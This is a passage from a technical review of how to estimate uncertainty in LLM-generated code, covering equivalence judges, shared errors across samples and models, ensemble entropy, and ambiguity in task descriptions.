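| Functional equivalence rate | 0.83–0.87 | 0.62–0.69 | 0.66–0.78 |
| Functional entropy | 0.83–0.86 | 0.63–0.70 | 0.67–0.84 |
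| Functional sets confidence | 0.83–0.86 | 0.62–0.70 | 0.68–0.84 |
| P(True) | 0.75–0.83 | 0.53–0.69 | 0.65–0.82 |

P(True) needs only one extra call to the model. It did best for two of the five models on SQL but was close to chance for two of the five on Java. On Python, the judge-based scores appear to do about as well as scores from running the programs. For GPT-4o-mini on LiveCodeBench, functional entropy reached 0.86, while the execution-based scores reached 0.82 to 0.84 in the separate experiments on semantic distance. The experiments used different sampling settings, so this comparison does not show that the judge is better.

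The strength of the judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, might partly explain the results, since it solves far more of the Python problems than GPT-4o-mini does. When GPT-4o-mini judged its own programs instead, the AUROC of functional entropy fell only from 0.86 to 0.84. The largest drop from using GPT-4o-mini as the judge was 0.065, for the equivalence rate on SQL queries by Gemini 2.5 Pro.

The low Java figures may reflect the benchmark more than the uncertainty scores. The five models solved between 51 and 91 per cent of the Python problems but between 48 and 57 per cent of the Java ones, where GPT-4o did better than Gemini 2.5 Pro. Such different models would be unlikely to get such similar Java results if ability decided them. Faulty tests or vague descriptions may be causing correct programs to be marked as wrong, though Bouchard and colleagues do not test this. Suppose 75 per cent of the programs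 were correct but the tests rejected a third of these at random. Half of the rejected programs would then be correct, and even a score that perfectly separated correct programs from incorrect ones would have an AUROC of only 0.75.

### Where the judge makes mistakes

When Bouchard and colleagues checked the judge by running programs, false merges were as rare on SQL as on Python, affecting 3 to 7 per cent of the SQL clusters with several members. But the Python check covered only 444 problems and left out cases with runtime errors. The SQL check compared only whether queries passed or failed, so two queries that failed in different ways counted as agreeing.

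False splits were more common, especially on SQL, which Bouchard and colleagues attribute to the many ways of writing the same query. The judge's instructions may also have contributed. For SQL, the judge had to answer "Not Equivalent" if any valid database could make the results differ, but for Python and Java it could treat "minor variations in edge case handling" as equivalent.

The looser instruction is risky for the leap-year programs. A judge could treat the 400-year rule as a minor edge case and merge samples 1 to 9, even though three of them give the wrong answer for the year 2000. The judge is also given only the two programs, so it has to guess which inputs are valid.

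Benchmarks better show how far to trust such judgements. *EquiBench* (Li, Wei and colleagues, 2025) tested 17 models on 2,400 pairs of programs, half of them equivalent. The best model, OpenAI's o3-mini, was right on 78.0 per cent of the pairs. It did worst on graphics-processor programs that a compiler had heavily restructured, where it recognised 90.5 per cent of the non-equivalent pairs but only 27.5 per cent of the equivalent ones. A judge with this bias would often put equivalent programs in separate groups.

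Newer models have nearly solved the easier versions of the task. *SCRBench* (Saghatchian, Mahzoun and colleagues, 2026) applied up to five small automatic edits to short Python programs and asked whether the result was equivalent to the original. Qwen3-235B was right on 99.7 per cent of the pairs when it reasoned in writing first. Without written reasoning it was right on 86 to 88 per cent, and its accuracy fell as the number of edits grew. Bouchard and colleagues told their judge to output only a verdict, so letting it reason first might reduce its errors, though each judgement would take more computation.

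Programs that different people write are harder to compare. Sun, Uchôa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models on Cross-Language Code Functional Equivalence*, used contest solutions in C++, Java and Python. When both programs were in the same language, o4-mini recognised 80 to 84 per cent of the equivalent pairs and 83 to 93 per cent of the non-equivalent ones. Difficulty had a large effect:

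| Pairs that o4-mini called equivalent | Easiest problems | Hardest problems |
|---|---|---|
| Equivalent pairs | 83.0% | 54.2% |
| Non-equivalent pairs | 5.5% | 33.3% |

This would make the functional equivalence rate much less informative on hard tasks. With o4-mini as the judge, if all ten samples were equivalent to the main answer, the rate would average 0.83 on the easiest problems and 0.54 on the hardest. If none were equivalent, it would average about 0.06 and 0.33. The gap between complete agreement and complete disagreement would therefore shrink from about 0.77 on the easiest problems to about 0.21 on the hardest.

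When o4-mini judged 900 pairs of programs three times each, its verdicts were inconsistent for 18 per cent of the pairs. Sun and colleagues examined 81 pairs that it had misjudged in at least two runs. Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3 Flash both misjudged 24 of these too, so adding more judges would not remove every error.

Some of those errors may come from the labels. Sun and colleagues call a pair non-equivalent if one solution passed the contest's tests and the other failed, but a program can fail only because it is slow, even if its results would be right. When the researchers analysed 72 of the misjudged pairs, they traced 17 to problems with the labels. Every pair also contained at least one accepted solution, so the results don't cover comparisons between two wrong programs, which a method for measuring uncertainty often has to make.

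Small models can be useless as judges of equivalence even when their overall accuracy looks ordinary. Mistral-7B called nearly every pair equivalent, which would merge all the samples. Saghatchian and colleagues found the opposite bias in GPT-4.1-nano, which recognised 99 per cent of the non-equivalent pairs but only 12 per cent of the equivalent ones. Anyone choosing a judge should therefore check its accuracy on equivalent and non-equivalent pairs separately.

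### When each method is practical

Symbolic execution suits short functions with few loops, simple inputs and stated limits on which inputs are valid. For the leap-year programs, it can quickly find a rare difference or prove that none exists. It is a poor default for contest problems, where CrossHair often times out. It also still needs a sandbox, because the design that Sharma and David describe runs the program's own code with symbols in place of ordinary values. A program that deletes files could delete them during the analysis.

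A language-model judge can compare programs without running them, so it is useful when the code needs a private database or unavailable software. Bouchard and colleagues prefer execution when good tests and a reliable environment exist. They found that, in most settings, five samples gave an AUROC within 0.01 to 0.02 of that from ten. Using five reduces the maximum number of judgements from 55 to 15.

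Whether judging costs more than writing the programs depends on the model that writes them. For GPT-4o on SQL, ten samples cost about 41 cents per task and judging them cost at most 2 cents. For Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite on Python, the samples cost half a cent and judging them cost between 0.9 and 5 cents, up to ten times as much.

SQL queries are good candidates for specialised provers because the database may be unavailable and the judge often classes equivalent correct queries as different. According to *EquiBench*, existing equivalence tools tend to focus on narrow domains such as SQL, including a 2023 method that expresses the comparison of two queries in linear integer arithmetic. Even a prover that covered only some queries could correct many of the judge's false splits, if the judge handled the rest.

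Bouchard and colleagues suggest dividing the work in a similar way for other languages. The judge would propose clusters, and a few generated tests would check the pairs where its judgment was uncertain. A test on the year 2000 would separate the leap-year programs that a lenient judge had merged.

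## What if the model is consistently wrong?

Even a perfect equivalence checker could not detect a mistake that all the samples share. If all ten leap-year programs omitted the 400-year rule, the entropy and the incoherence would both be 0, and a proof of equivalence would show only that the programs agree. Tests that the same model writes may contain the same mistake.

### How often one model repeats a mistake

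Wei and colleagues measured how often models are consistently wrong on the easy problems in LiveCodeBench. They drew six programs per problem from each of two open models, GLM4-9B and Qwen3-8B, and grouped them by their outputs on the benchmark's hidden tests. Among problems with at least three wrong programs, five or six of the six programs shared the same wrong behaviour 31 per cent of the time for GLM4-9B and 49 per cent for Qwen3-8B. The entropy in these cases is at most 0.45 nats, so the models look fairly certain.

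In one example, a program must remove numbers from the end of a list until it has collected every number from 1 to *k*, and return how many it removed. Qwen3-8B wrote three different-looking programs that all counted only the numbers between 1 and *k*, and their entropy was 0.

Both models are small, but larger ones can also be consistently wrong. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, studied 50 answers per question from GPT-4.1 on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options each. When at least 80 per cent of the answers agreed, the majority answer was wrong 48 per cent of the time. GPT-4.1-mini's answers agreed less often and were slightly more accurate. Some of the agreement among GPT-4.1's answers came from the multiple-choice format. When Ding shuffled the options on 48 questions, the majority answer kept the same content on only 56 per cent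 of them. Programs have no option letters, so the 48 per cent error rate may not carry over to code.

### Ensemble semantic entropy

Wei and colleagues propose sampling from several models, on the assumption that different models tend to make different mistakes. Let *p*_ℓ(*s*) be the probability that model ℓ gives to behaviour *s*, and let *p̄*(*s*) be the average of these probabilities over *L* models. Ensemble semantic entropy is the ordinary entropy of the average:

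ESE = −Σ *p̄*(*s*) ln *p̄*(*s*), summed over all behaviours *s*

It splits into two parts. Since *p̄* is an average over models, the sum equals the average over models of −Σ *p*_ℓ(*s*) ln *p̄*(*s*). For each model, we can write

−ln *p̄*(*s*) = −ln *p*_ℓ(*s*) + ln(*p*_ℓ(*s*)/*p̄*(*s*))

When weighted by *p*_ℓ(*s*) and summed over behaviours, the first term gives the model's own entropy. The second gives the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the model's distribution and the average one. Therefore:

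ESE = average entropy within each model + average divergence of each model from *p̄*

The second part is the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the models. It is 0 if they all have the same distribution over behaviours, and reaches its maximum, ln *L*, if no two models share any behaviour. The table gives the formula's results, in nats, for two models on the leap-year task.

| Model A's programs | Model B's programs | Average entropy within models | Divergence between models | ESE |
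|---|---|---|---|---|
| All omit the 400-year rule | All check only divisibility by 4 | 0 | ln 2 = 0.69 | 0.69 |
| All omit the 400-year rule | All omit the 400-year rule | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| All correct | All omit the 400-year rule | 0 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| All correct | Six equally common wrong behaviours | 0.90 | 0.69 | 1.59 |

In the first row, each model looks certain on its own, and only comparing them shows that something is wrong. In the second row, the models make the same mistake, so the score is still 0. The last two rows show that adding a weaker model can make a task look uncertain even though the stronger model always solves it.

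When Wei and colleagues drew three programs from each of two models instead of six from one, the share of problems with a wrong cluster of five or more programs fell to 6 per cent. A cluster that large must contain programs from both models, so the figure measures shared mistakes. But the total includes problems that only one model got wrong, where the three or four wrong programs are too few to form such a cluster. Among the problems that both models failed, the share must be at least as high and is probably higher.

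### What the second model added

Wei and colleagues then compared twelve programs from one model with six from each of two models. The table shows how strongly entropy over behaviour clusters correlated with the average share of hidden tests passed. The models in the first three pairs come from different families, and those in the last three come from the same family.

| First model | Second model | First alone | Second alone | Both |
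|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | GLM4-9B | −0.674 | −0.737 | −0.740 |
| gpt-oss-20B | Qwen3-Coder-30B | −0.596 | −0.668 | −0.712 |
| Qwen3-Coder-485B | gpt-oss-120B | −0.630 | −0.669 | −0.664 |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | Qwen3-8B | −0.668 | −0.674 | −0.699 |
| Qwen3-14B | Qwen3-8B | −0.686 | −0.674 | −0.704 |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | −0.669 | −0.596 | −0.675 |

Wei and colleagues report larger gains from pairing models from different families than from the same family, measured against the first model alone. Most of that advantage disappears when the baseline is the better of the two models. GLM4-9B alone did almost as well as its pair with Qwen3-8B, and gpt-oss-120B alone did slightly better than its pair with Qwen3-Coder-485B. The comparison is also imperfect because a pair's average success rate includes programs from both models.

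The second model helped more clearly with deciding which answers to accept. Wei and colleagues returned a program from the largest cluster if the entropy was below a threshold, set so that 5 per cent of wrong answers were accepted. With the second model, the share of correct answers accepted rose from 0.40 to 0.72 for Qwen3-8B, from 0.18 to 0.49 for Qwen3-Coder-30B, and from 0.41 to 0.60 for gpt-oss-20B. Qwen3-Coder-30B had the largest relative gain, and its partner in the correlation experiment was from its own family, so a second model from the same developer can still be useful.

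For two models only, Qwen3-Coder-30B and gpt-oss-20B, the share of correct answers accepted almost exactly doubles when the limit on the share of wrong answers accepted rises from 5 to 10 per cent. This would happen if at least a tenth of the wrong answers had an entropy of 0 and the figures for stricter limits came from drawing a straight line down to zero. If so, no entropy threshold could keep the share of wrong answers accepted to 5 per cent for those models.

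Wei and colleagues also used the score to decide when to pass a task to a larger model. Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-Coder-30B each wrote five programs and revised them using the task's public tests. The system kept an answer if enough programs passed those tests and the passing programs mostly agreed. It kept answers for 70 per cent of tasks, and 92 per cent of those answers were right. With Qwen3-Coder-30B alone, it kept answers for 77 per cent of tasks, and 87 per cent were right. Adding Qwen3-8B reduced the wrong answers the system kept from about 10 per cent of all tasks to 5.5 per cent.

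### When people write the programs separately

Engineers relied on the same assumption about human programmers long before language models. In N-version programming, separate teams write the same program, and the system runs every version and uses the majority's output. This is expected to improve reliability only if the versions fail independently. Some engineers also argued that the output didn't need checking if two versions agreed, which is the same reasoning behind agreement scores.

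In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Twenty-seven students at two universities each wrote a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. Every program passed 200 random tests before the researchers ran it on a million more. Six programs never failed, and the worst was right on more than 99 per cent of inputs. However, two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, about ten times the 126 that the researchers' test statistic implies for independent failures. On two inputs, eight programs failed at once.

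About half of the faults appeared in more than one program. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which can give a different result at limited precision. More than one programmer checked whether three points lie on a line by looking for an angle of 0 degrees and forgot that 180 degrees also counts.

Programs with the same fault do not always fail on the same inputs. Forgetting the 180-degree case made one program fail on 231 inputs and another on only 37 of those inputs. Disagreement between the two programs on the other 194 could therefore expose the fault. Knight and Leveson limit their conclusion to this one application. They warn that N-version programming may be less reliable than calculations based on independence predict, but they do not reject it.

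Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with 69 combinations of coding agent, model and programming language. Forty-eight programs passed the initial tests, and 27 of those made no errors on a million inputs. Two or more programs failed on the same input in 429 cases, compared with 115 expected if the programs had failed independently. The most common fault was computing the circle that passes through three points instead of the smallest circle that contains them.

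Using different agents did little to prevent programs from failing on the same inputs. When both programs in a pair failed on at least one input, they failed on exactly the same inputs in 34 of 52 pairs from the same agent (65%) and 87 of 158 pairs from different agents (55%).

Voting among three programs still reduced the average number of failures from 387 to 131. One would expect the second figure if 18 of the 48 programs failed on the same 419 inputs, and a vote failed on those inputs whenever at least two of its three programs were among the 18. In that case, about 31 per cent of the possible groups of three would give a wrong majority, but all three programs would share the fault in only 5 per cent of the possible groups. In the remaining groups with a wrong majority, at least one program would disagree.

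An uncertainty score can use that disagreement even when the majority is wrong, so a set of programs can be much more useful for warning of an error than for choosing the answer. But the test inputs must include at least one of the 419 on which the programs differ. A list of 1,000 random inputs would include one only about a third of the time.

### Do different language models make different mistakes?

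Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for how often two models are both wrong. If their error rates are *p*₁ and *p*₂, and ρ is the correlation between their errors, the probability is:

*p*₁*p*₂ + ρ√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂))

Suppose two models are each wrong on 20 per cent of tasks. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong on 4 per cent of tasks, but a correlation of 0.36 between their errors raises this to 9.8 per cent. Reducing the correlation to 0.26 lowers it only to 8.2 per cent, while halving both error rates at the original correlation lowers it to 4.2 per cent. A more accurate second model can therefore help more than a less closely related one.

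Gorbett and colleagues found a similar pattern when 15 open models judged whether claims were true. In one comparison, they trained simple classifiers to read the judgements from the models' activations. Pairing models from different families reduced the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8 to 8.9 per cent.

An ensemble fails to warn of an error only when the models are wrong in the same way. Two wrong programs may behave differently, unlike two wrong answers to a true-or-false question, which are always the same. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often models make the same mistake on multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same option 60 per cent of the time on one leaderboard and 42 per cent on another, compared with the 33 and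 13 per cent expected if they had chosen randomly among the wrong options.

Ding found signs of the same problem between models from different developers, although the samples are small. GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 were both wrong on 14 science questions and chose the same wrong option on 10, about twice as many as chance would predict. GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4.7 chose the same wrong option on 6 of the 12 questions they both got wrong, which was not statistically significant. Each question had only three wrong options, but a program can be wrong in many more ways, so two incorrect programs may behave the same way less often.

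For code, the most direct evidence comes from *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026). They compared programs from 12 models on 224 contest problems of medium difficulty, excluding programs that failed three basic tests. On ordinary inputs, an average of 66 per cent of program pairs failed the same tests significantly more often than they would if their failures were independent. On edge cases, such as the largest allowed input, the average was 72 per cent.

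Mixing models helped, but the failures were still far from independent. When three programs came from the same model, majority voting achieved 27 per cent of the gain that independent failures would allow, compared with 44 per cent when they came from different models. The best pair of models had a reliability of 0.97, below the best single model's 0.98.

An inspection of about 650 faulty programs found that different failures often had the same cause. On one problem, 34 programs failed in 16 different patterns, but most of the programs relied on overall measurements, such as the size of a grid, and ignored how its values were arranged. An agreement score can detect a fault like this more easily than one that makes every program fail on exactly the same inputs, such as a method too slow for large inputs.

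Researchers disagree about whether better models share fewer mistakes with other models. Kim and colleagues found that more accurate models were more likely to share wrong answers, even when they came from different developers. Nogueira and colleagues found that the failures of stronger models overlapped less with those of other models. They suggest that stronger models avoid simple errors that weaker ones share. The two studies also used different measures. Kim and colleagues counted how often two models gave the same answer when both were wrong, while Nogueira and colleagues compared which tests the programs failed. Neither study establishes how often today's strongest models share mistakes in code, so anyone building an ensemble would need to measure this on their own kind of task.

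With three or more models, knowing exactly how often each pair fails together is not enough to work out how often all of them do. Suppose three models are each wrong on half of all tasks, and any two are both wrong on a quarter. All three might never be wrong together, or they might be on as many as a quarter of the tasks. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) therefore recommends measuring how often all the models fail at once. In its experiments, this happened on 5.2 per cent of the problems in a mathematics benchmark and on none of 130 science questions.

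### Showing a model its own answer

Someone with access to only one model can test whether its answers depend on what it has just seen. Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues proposed such a method for questions in 2024, and Sharma and David adapted it to code:

1. Draw several programs and record their probabilities.
2. Add each program to the prompt in turn and ask the model for another.
3. Group the programs by behaviour.
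4. Measure how strongly the second behaviour depends on the first.

The measure in step 4 is mutual information. Let *p*(*i*) be the probability that the first program has behaviour *i*, *p*(*t* | *i*) the probability that the second then has behaviour *t*, and *p*(*t*) the overall probability of *t* in the second round. Then:

*I* = Σ *p*(*i*) *p*(*t* | *i*) ln(*p*(*t* | *i*)/*p*(*t*)), summed over all pairs of behaviours

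The idea is that a model that knows several acceptable answers should not change its preferences after seeing one of them, while a model that lacks knowledge is easier to influence. Suppose half of a model's leap-year programs are correct and half omit the 400-year rule. If the second program is equally likely to be either kind whatever the first was, *I* is 0. If the model always repeats the behaviour it saw, *I* is ln 2 = 0.69 nats. If it does so 80 per cent of the time, *I* is 0.19 nats.

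This method also misses a mistake that all the samples share. When every sample in both rounds behaves the same way, *p*(*t* | *i*) and *p*(*t*) are both 1, so *I* is 0. In a worked example by Sharma and David, three equivalent correct programs give this result, and three equivalent wrong ones would too. To test a consistent model this way, someone would have to show it a program that behaves differently from any it had produced.

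The method worked poorly on code even when samples varied. For GPT-3.5 on LiveCodeBench, mutual information correlated with correctness at −0.22 on easy problems and −0.24 on medium ones, compared with about −0.5 for entropy over the same kind of clusters. For CodeGen-6B on easy problems, the correlation was −0.17. Sharma and David suggest that the problems were too clear for the method to help. If only one behaviour is right, any difference in behaviour is evidence of an error, and a score designed to ignore harmless variation may discard some of that evidence.

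Their calculation may also be wrong. In a second worked example, three clusters give a mutual information of 2.18 nats, although the maximum for three outcomes is ln 3 = 1.10. The example's nine joint probabilities add up to 1.09 instead of 1. If the experiments used the same arithmetic, it contributed to the weak correlations, which are then poor evidence of how well the method could work on code.

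### Temperature and prompt changes

Raising the temperature makes rare behaviours easier to find. Suppose a program's behaviour depends on one choice between two tokens, and the model gives the wrong token a probability of 0.99 and the right one 0.01. At temperature 1, ten samples include the right token about 10 per cent of the time. At temperature 2, the right token's probability rises to 0.09, and ten samples include it about 62 per cent of the time.

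For a single choice like this, a higher temperature adds no new information about the model. It brings all such probabilities closer to one half but keeps them in the same order, so enough samples at temperature 1 would rank the tasks the same way. A higher temperature does reduce the number of samples needed, but a behaviour to which the model gives almost no probability will still be missing from any practical number of samples.

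Valentin and colleagues found that raising the temperature exposed disagreement on more of the tasks with errors. But real programs involve many choices, and a higher temperature can add mistakes to tasks that the model would otherwise solve, so some of the extra disagreement may come from these new errors. Kim and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Wu and colleagues, which found that a model's code varied less than the code in its training data and that changing the temperature or the prompt did not solve this.

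Nogueira and colleagues tested three prompts, which were a plain request, a request to reason step by step, and a request for an unconventional solution. Voting among three programs written with the same prompt gave 41 per cent of the gain expected if programs failed independently, compared with 44 per cent when the prompts were mixed. In Ding's data, 53 students wrote their own prompts. On 28 per cent of the science questions, GPT-4.1 was confidently wrong for every student who tried the question, although usually only two or three students had tried it.

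A new prompt can help when the model has the knowledge but the first wording did not bring it out, as in the factual questions that Simhi and colleagues studied. In Ding's experiments, asking GPT-4.1-mini to reason step by step reduced the error rate among its high-agreement answers from 39 to 28 per cent. If rewording the leap-year task makes some programs include the 400-year rule, the earlier agreement depended on the wording. But if the model never learned the rule, its programs are likely to omit it unless the prompt states it.

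## What if several different behaviours are all correct?

Programs can disagree even when all of them are correct, because some tasks have more than one correct output. For example, if two routes between stations are equally short, a program that finds a shortest route may return either.

Programs can also disagree because the description is ambiguous and they implement different readings of it. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Clarity Is Not Assumed*, give the example of removing "duplicate occurrences" from the list 1, 2, 2, 3, 4, 4, 5. Dropping every number that repeats leaves 1, 3, 5, while keeping one copy of each leaves 1, 2, 3, 4, 5.

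Outputs may also differ only in form. Two database queries can return the same rows in a different order, two calculations can differ in the last decimal place, and two programs can reject an input with different types of error.

### When disagreement proves nothing

Suppose the task is to list students by score, highest first, and the user doesn't care how the program orders students with equal scores. Ten correct programs break ties in four ways:

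| Order of tied students | Programs | Output if Bo, Al and Cy tie, in that input order |
|---|---|---|
| As in the input | 4 | Bo, Al, Cy |
| Alphabetical | 3 | Al, Bo, Cy |
| Reverse of the input | 2 | Cy, Al, Bo |
| Reverse alphabetical | 1 | Cy, Bo, Al |

If the test inputs include this tie, the entropy is 1.28 nats and the largest cluster mass is 0.4. The leap-year samples had an entropy of 0.90 nats and a largest mass of 0.6, although four of them were wrong. Both scores therefore rank the set with no wrong programs as less reliable.

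If every test input contains such a tie, two randomly drawn programs differ with probability 1 − (0.4² + 0.3² + 0.2² + 0.1²) = 0.70. The inequality that Valentin and colleagues proved would then give an error of at least 0.35, but the true error is 0. The inequality fails here because it assumes that each input has a single right output. Ravuri and Amarasinghe exclude tasks that accept any permutation or tie-break for the same reason.

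Evidence from question answering suggests that the effect is large. *Why Don't You Know?* (2026) compares 539 questions that have one right answer with matched questions that accept any of several. It measures how well an uncertainty score ranks good answers above bad ones, on a scale where 0 is a random order and 1 is a perfect one. Semantic entropy averaged 0.589 over five models on the questions with one right answer and 0.429 on the others. All 16 methods tested did worse when several answers were acceptable.

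### Comparing only what matters

The simplest fix is to normalise outputs by converting them to a standard form before comparison. A method can sort database rows, round numbers, or replace every error type with a single label. In the student example, putting tied names in alphabetical order merges all ten programs into one cluster, and the entropy falls to 0.

Normalising outputs can cause a false merge when their form matters. If a user asks for employees in order of salary, sorting the rows before comparing them hides the error in a query that returned them in the wrong order. Rounding can also leave false splits, since 0.1249 and 0.1251 become 0.12 and 0.13 at two decimal places.

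A checker is code that accepts any valid answer. For the student task, it would confirm that every student appears exactly once and that no score is followed by a higher one. But a complete checker is an oracle, so anyone who has one can test each program instead of estimating uncertainty. Each task also needs its own checker, and if a model writes it, the checker may contain the same misreading of the task as the programs.

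A partial checker can still be useful. In a shortest-route task, a checker can easily confirm that a route uses only real connections, but it would have to solve the task again to confirm that no shorter route exists. All the shortest routes between two stations have the same length, so if two programs return valid routes of lengths 7 and 9, the longer one must be wrong. If the method compares only a quantity that is the same for every correct output, disagreement is once again proof of an error. The inequality between incoherence and error then holds for that quantity too, but it doesn't cover errors that leave the quantity unchanged.

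A method can also group programs by which properties of the specification their outputs satisfy. *Using Semantic Distance to Estimate Uncertainty in LLM-Based Code Generation* does this for BigCodeBench, whose tasks can involve random operations and side effects and often accept a range of outputs. The researchers found exact output matching too brittle because it put valid programs in different groups. So they used whitebox fuzzing, which generates inputs by analysing a program's branches, to target conditions in the specification, and grouped programs by the conditions they met.

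With this grouping, DSDE had an AUROC of 0.668 for GPT-4o-mini on BigCodeBench, compared with 0.844 on LiveCodeBench with exact matching. The researchers do not report an AUROC for exact matching on BigCodeBench, so it is unclear how much the new grouping helped. The grouping can also hide errors, because two programs that meet the same conditions share a cluster even if one breaks a rule the conditions don't cover.

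Metamorphic relations test a program without comparing it with others. Each relation states how the program's output should change when its input changes in a known way. For example, adding a student to the list should not change the order of two others with different scores. A program that breaks this rule is wrong, however it handles ties. But a program that lists the lowest scores first also obeys the rule, so passing is weak evidence that a program is correct. Checking each relation also takes extra runs, and someone has to establish that the relation follows from the task.

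### Descriptions with more than one reading

If the user wants one behaviour but the description allows others, treating them all as correct would be a mistake. Yang and colleagues call a description ambiguous for code generation only if two plausible readings require different outputs on some input. Their benchmark, Orchid, has 1,304 tasks, each with four ambiguous versions. Every model performed worse on the ambiguous versions, with a drop of more than 30 per cent for GPT-4. Models also often wrote incompatible programs for the same description.

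Some of that fall may come from lost information rather than ambiguity. One Orchid description specifies "the product of the digits" of a number, but the original HumanEval task uses only the odd digits, a restriction few people would guess. A model that multiplies all the digits has followed the description but would fail the original task's tests.

The four HumanEval descriptions that Ravuri and Amarasinghe rewrote show that a model can misread a description with high confidence. Each needed one extra sentence:

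| Task | What the new sentence clarifies | Example already in the description |
|---|---|---|
| Sort numbers by the sum of their digits | In a negative number, only the first digit counts as negative | −1, −11, 1, −12, 11 is the right order |
| Check whether the overlap of two intervals has a prime length | The length of (a, b) is b − a | The overlap (2, 3) has length 1 |
| Check whether a text ends in a single letter | Spaces at the end count | "apple pi e" followed by a space gives False |
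| Evaluate an expression | The usual order of operations applies | 2 + 3 × 4 − 5 gives 9 |

GPT-4o answered confidently and correctly after these changes, which shows that it could write the programs, but the researchers knew the right answers when they chose the new sentences. Each original description contained an example that ruled out the misreading. In the last row, the example gives 9 for the expression, while working from left to right gives 15. Running the programs on these examples could have exposed the misreadings.

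*Automated Repair of Ambiguous Natural Language Requirements* (Jia, Morris and colleagues, 2025) presents SpecFix, a method that uses such examples to choose between behaviours. It samples 20 programs, clusters them by behaviour and checks each cluster against the examples in the description. If any clusters pass every example, it selects the largest of them. Otherwise, it asks the model to repair a program from the largest cluster. The model then rewords the description to favour the selected behaviour and exclude the others.

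Across three models on HumanEval+ and MBPP+, SpecFix changed about 24 per cent of the descriptions. For those descriptions, average pass@1 rose from 46 to 61 per cent. Over all tasks, it rose by about 3.6 percentage points. Jia and colleagues report an absolute gain of 4.3 per cent, but their table shows that this is the relative increase.

Most of the benefit came from the examples. For GPT-4o on HumanEval+, pass@1 rose by 0.9 per cent when SpecFix tried only to reduce entropy, by 4.2 per cent when it tried only to satisfy the examples, and by 6.8 per cent when it did both. Reducing entropy makes the programs agree more, but only the examples give evidence of which behaviour the user wants.

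### Turning disagreement into a question

When a description has no examples, the user may have to settle its meaning. Mu, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *ClarifyGPT*, introduced a method that uses disagreement to decide when to ask:

1. Ask a model for test inputs and mutate them to produce more.
2. Sample several programs and run them on all the inputs.
3. If every output matches, return one of the programs.
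4. Otherwise, show the model one program from each cluster and ask it to write questions about the differences.
5. Add the user's answers to the description and generate a new program.

With GPT-4, this flagged 140 of 427 MBPP tasks and produced an average of 2.85 questions for each. Ten people answered the questions, and pass@1 rose from 71.0 to 80.8 per cent. That is a net gain of about 42 tasks, so the questions helped on roughly a third of the flagged tasks if they did no harm on the others.

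The participants also saw the unit tests, with their expected outputs, so their answers may have been better than a typical user's. Jia and colleagues tested a version in which a model answered the questions using only the examples in the description, and the average gain was about 0.4 percentage points. A real user would probably do better, because they know what they want even if they haven't written it down. The questions could also be poor. In one case, the model asked five questions, four of which were irrelevant to how its programs differed, and the share of passing programs fell from 10 per cent to 0.

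Asking a model directly whether a description is ambiguous has not worked well either. Yang and colleagues found that models flagged ambiguity too often and failed to locate its source. For *ClarifyCodeBench*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2026) deleted one to three details from each of 419 LiveCodeBench tasks and let six models ask for the missing information before writing code. The models asked too few questions. GPT-5 averaged 0.70 questions per task, although the tasks needed about 1.65. Its pass@1 was 41.1 per cent, compared with 52.5 per cent with the full description. The gap for the other models ranged from 7.8 to 19.8 percentage points. *Can Code Language Models Learn Clarification-Seeking Behaviors?* (2025) instead trains a model to ask questions.

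Models were especially poor at asking about comparison rules, such as how to break ties. The best model asked the right question in 12.5 per cent of cases. Disagreement between sampled programs could help, because programs that break ties differently give different outputs on an input that contains a tie. A tool could show the user that input and ask which output is right, so the user wouldn't need to read any code. The question would waste the user's time if any order were acceptable, and the tool would never ask it if all the sampled programs broke ties the same way.

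### Ambiguity or missing knowledge?

The leap-year samples show why it is hard to tell what causes a disagreement. In the older Julian calendar, which Russia still used in 1900, every year divisible by 4 is a leap year. Sample 10 checks only that, so it would be correct if the user meant the Julian calendar. Samples 7 to 9 leave out the 400-year rule and match neither calendar.

If sample 10 was an attempt at the Julian rule, the choice of calendar accounts for 0.33 of the 0.90 nats of total entropy, and disagreement about the Gregorian rule accounts for the other 0.57. If it was instead a careless attempt at the Gregorian rule, none of the entropy comes from ambiguity. The ten programs are the same in both cases, so no calculation based only on their outputs can determine which explanation is right.

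Mu and colleagues assume that clear descriptions usually lead to programs that behave alike, and unclear ones to programs that behave differently. The divergent programs in Orchid give this some support. But ClarifyGPT's rule classed 16 per cent of HumanEval+ descriptions as ambiguous for Qwen2.5-Coder, 18 per cent for DeepSeek-V3 and 36 per cent for GPT-4o. The descriptions were the same for all three, so much of the difference must come from the models.

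SpecFix's results also suggest a mixture of causes. When one model reworded descriptions, the other models' pass@1 rose by an average of 4.7 percentage points, compared with 15 for the model that did the rewording. On the 65 HumanEval+ descriptions that GPT-4o changed, its pass@1 rose from 58 to 72 per cent, while DeepSeek-V3's fell from 73 to 71. DeepSeek-V3 could already solve most of those tasks from the original wording, so GPT-4o's difficulty with them was partly due to the model rather than the wording.

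A model's programs can also all agree when the task is ambiguous. Jia and colleagues describe a task to delete "repeating" connections in a network, which could mean deleting every copy or keeping the first. All 20 programs from DeepSeek-V3 kept the first copy, although an example in the description showed that this was wrong. Ren and colleagues report a similar case, in which DeepSeek-Coder had to write a program that returns the "even digits" between two integers. The entropy was only 0.0485, and none of the programs passed.

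These cases fit a wider pattern in question answering. *Why Don't You Know?* removed key details from questions so that no one could answer them without clarification. Models tended to choose one meaning and answer with too much confidence, so the ambiguity lowered the uncertainty scores.

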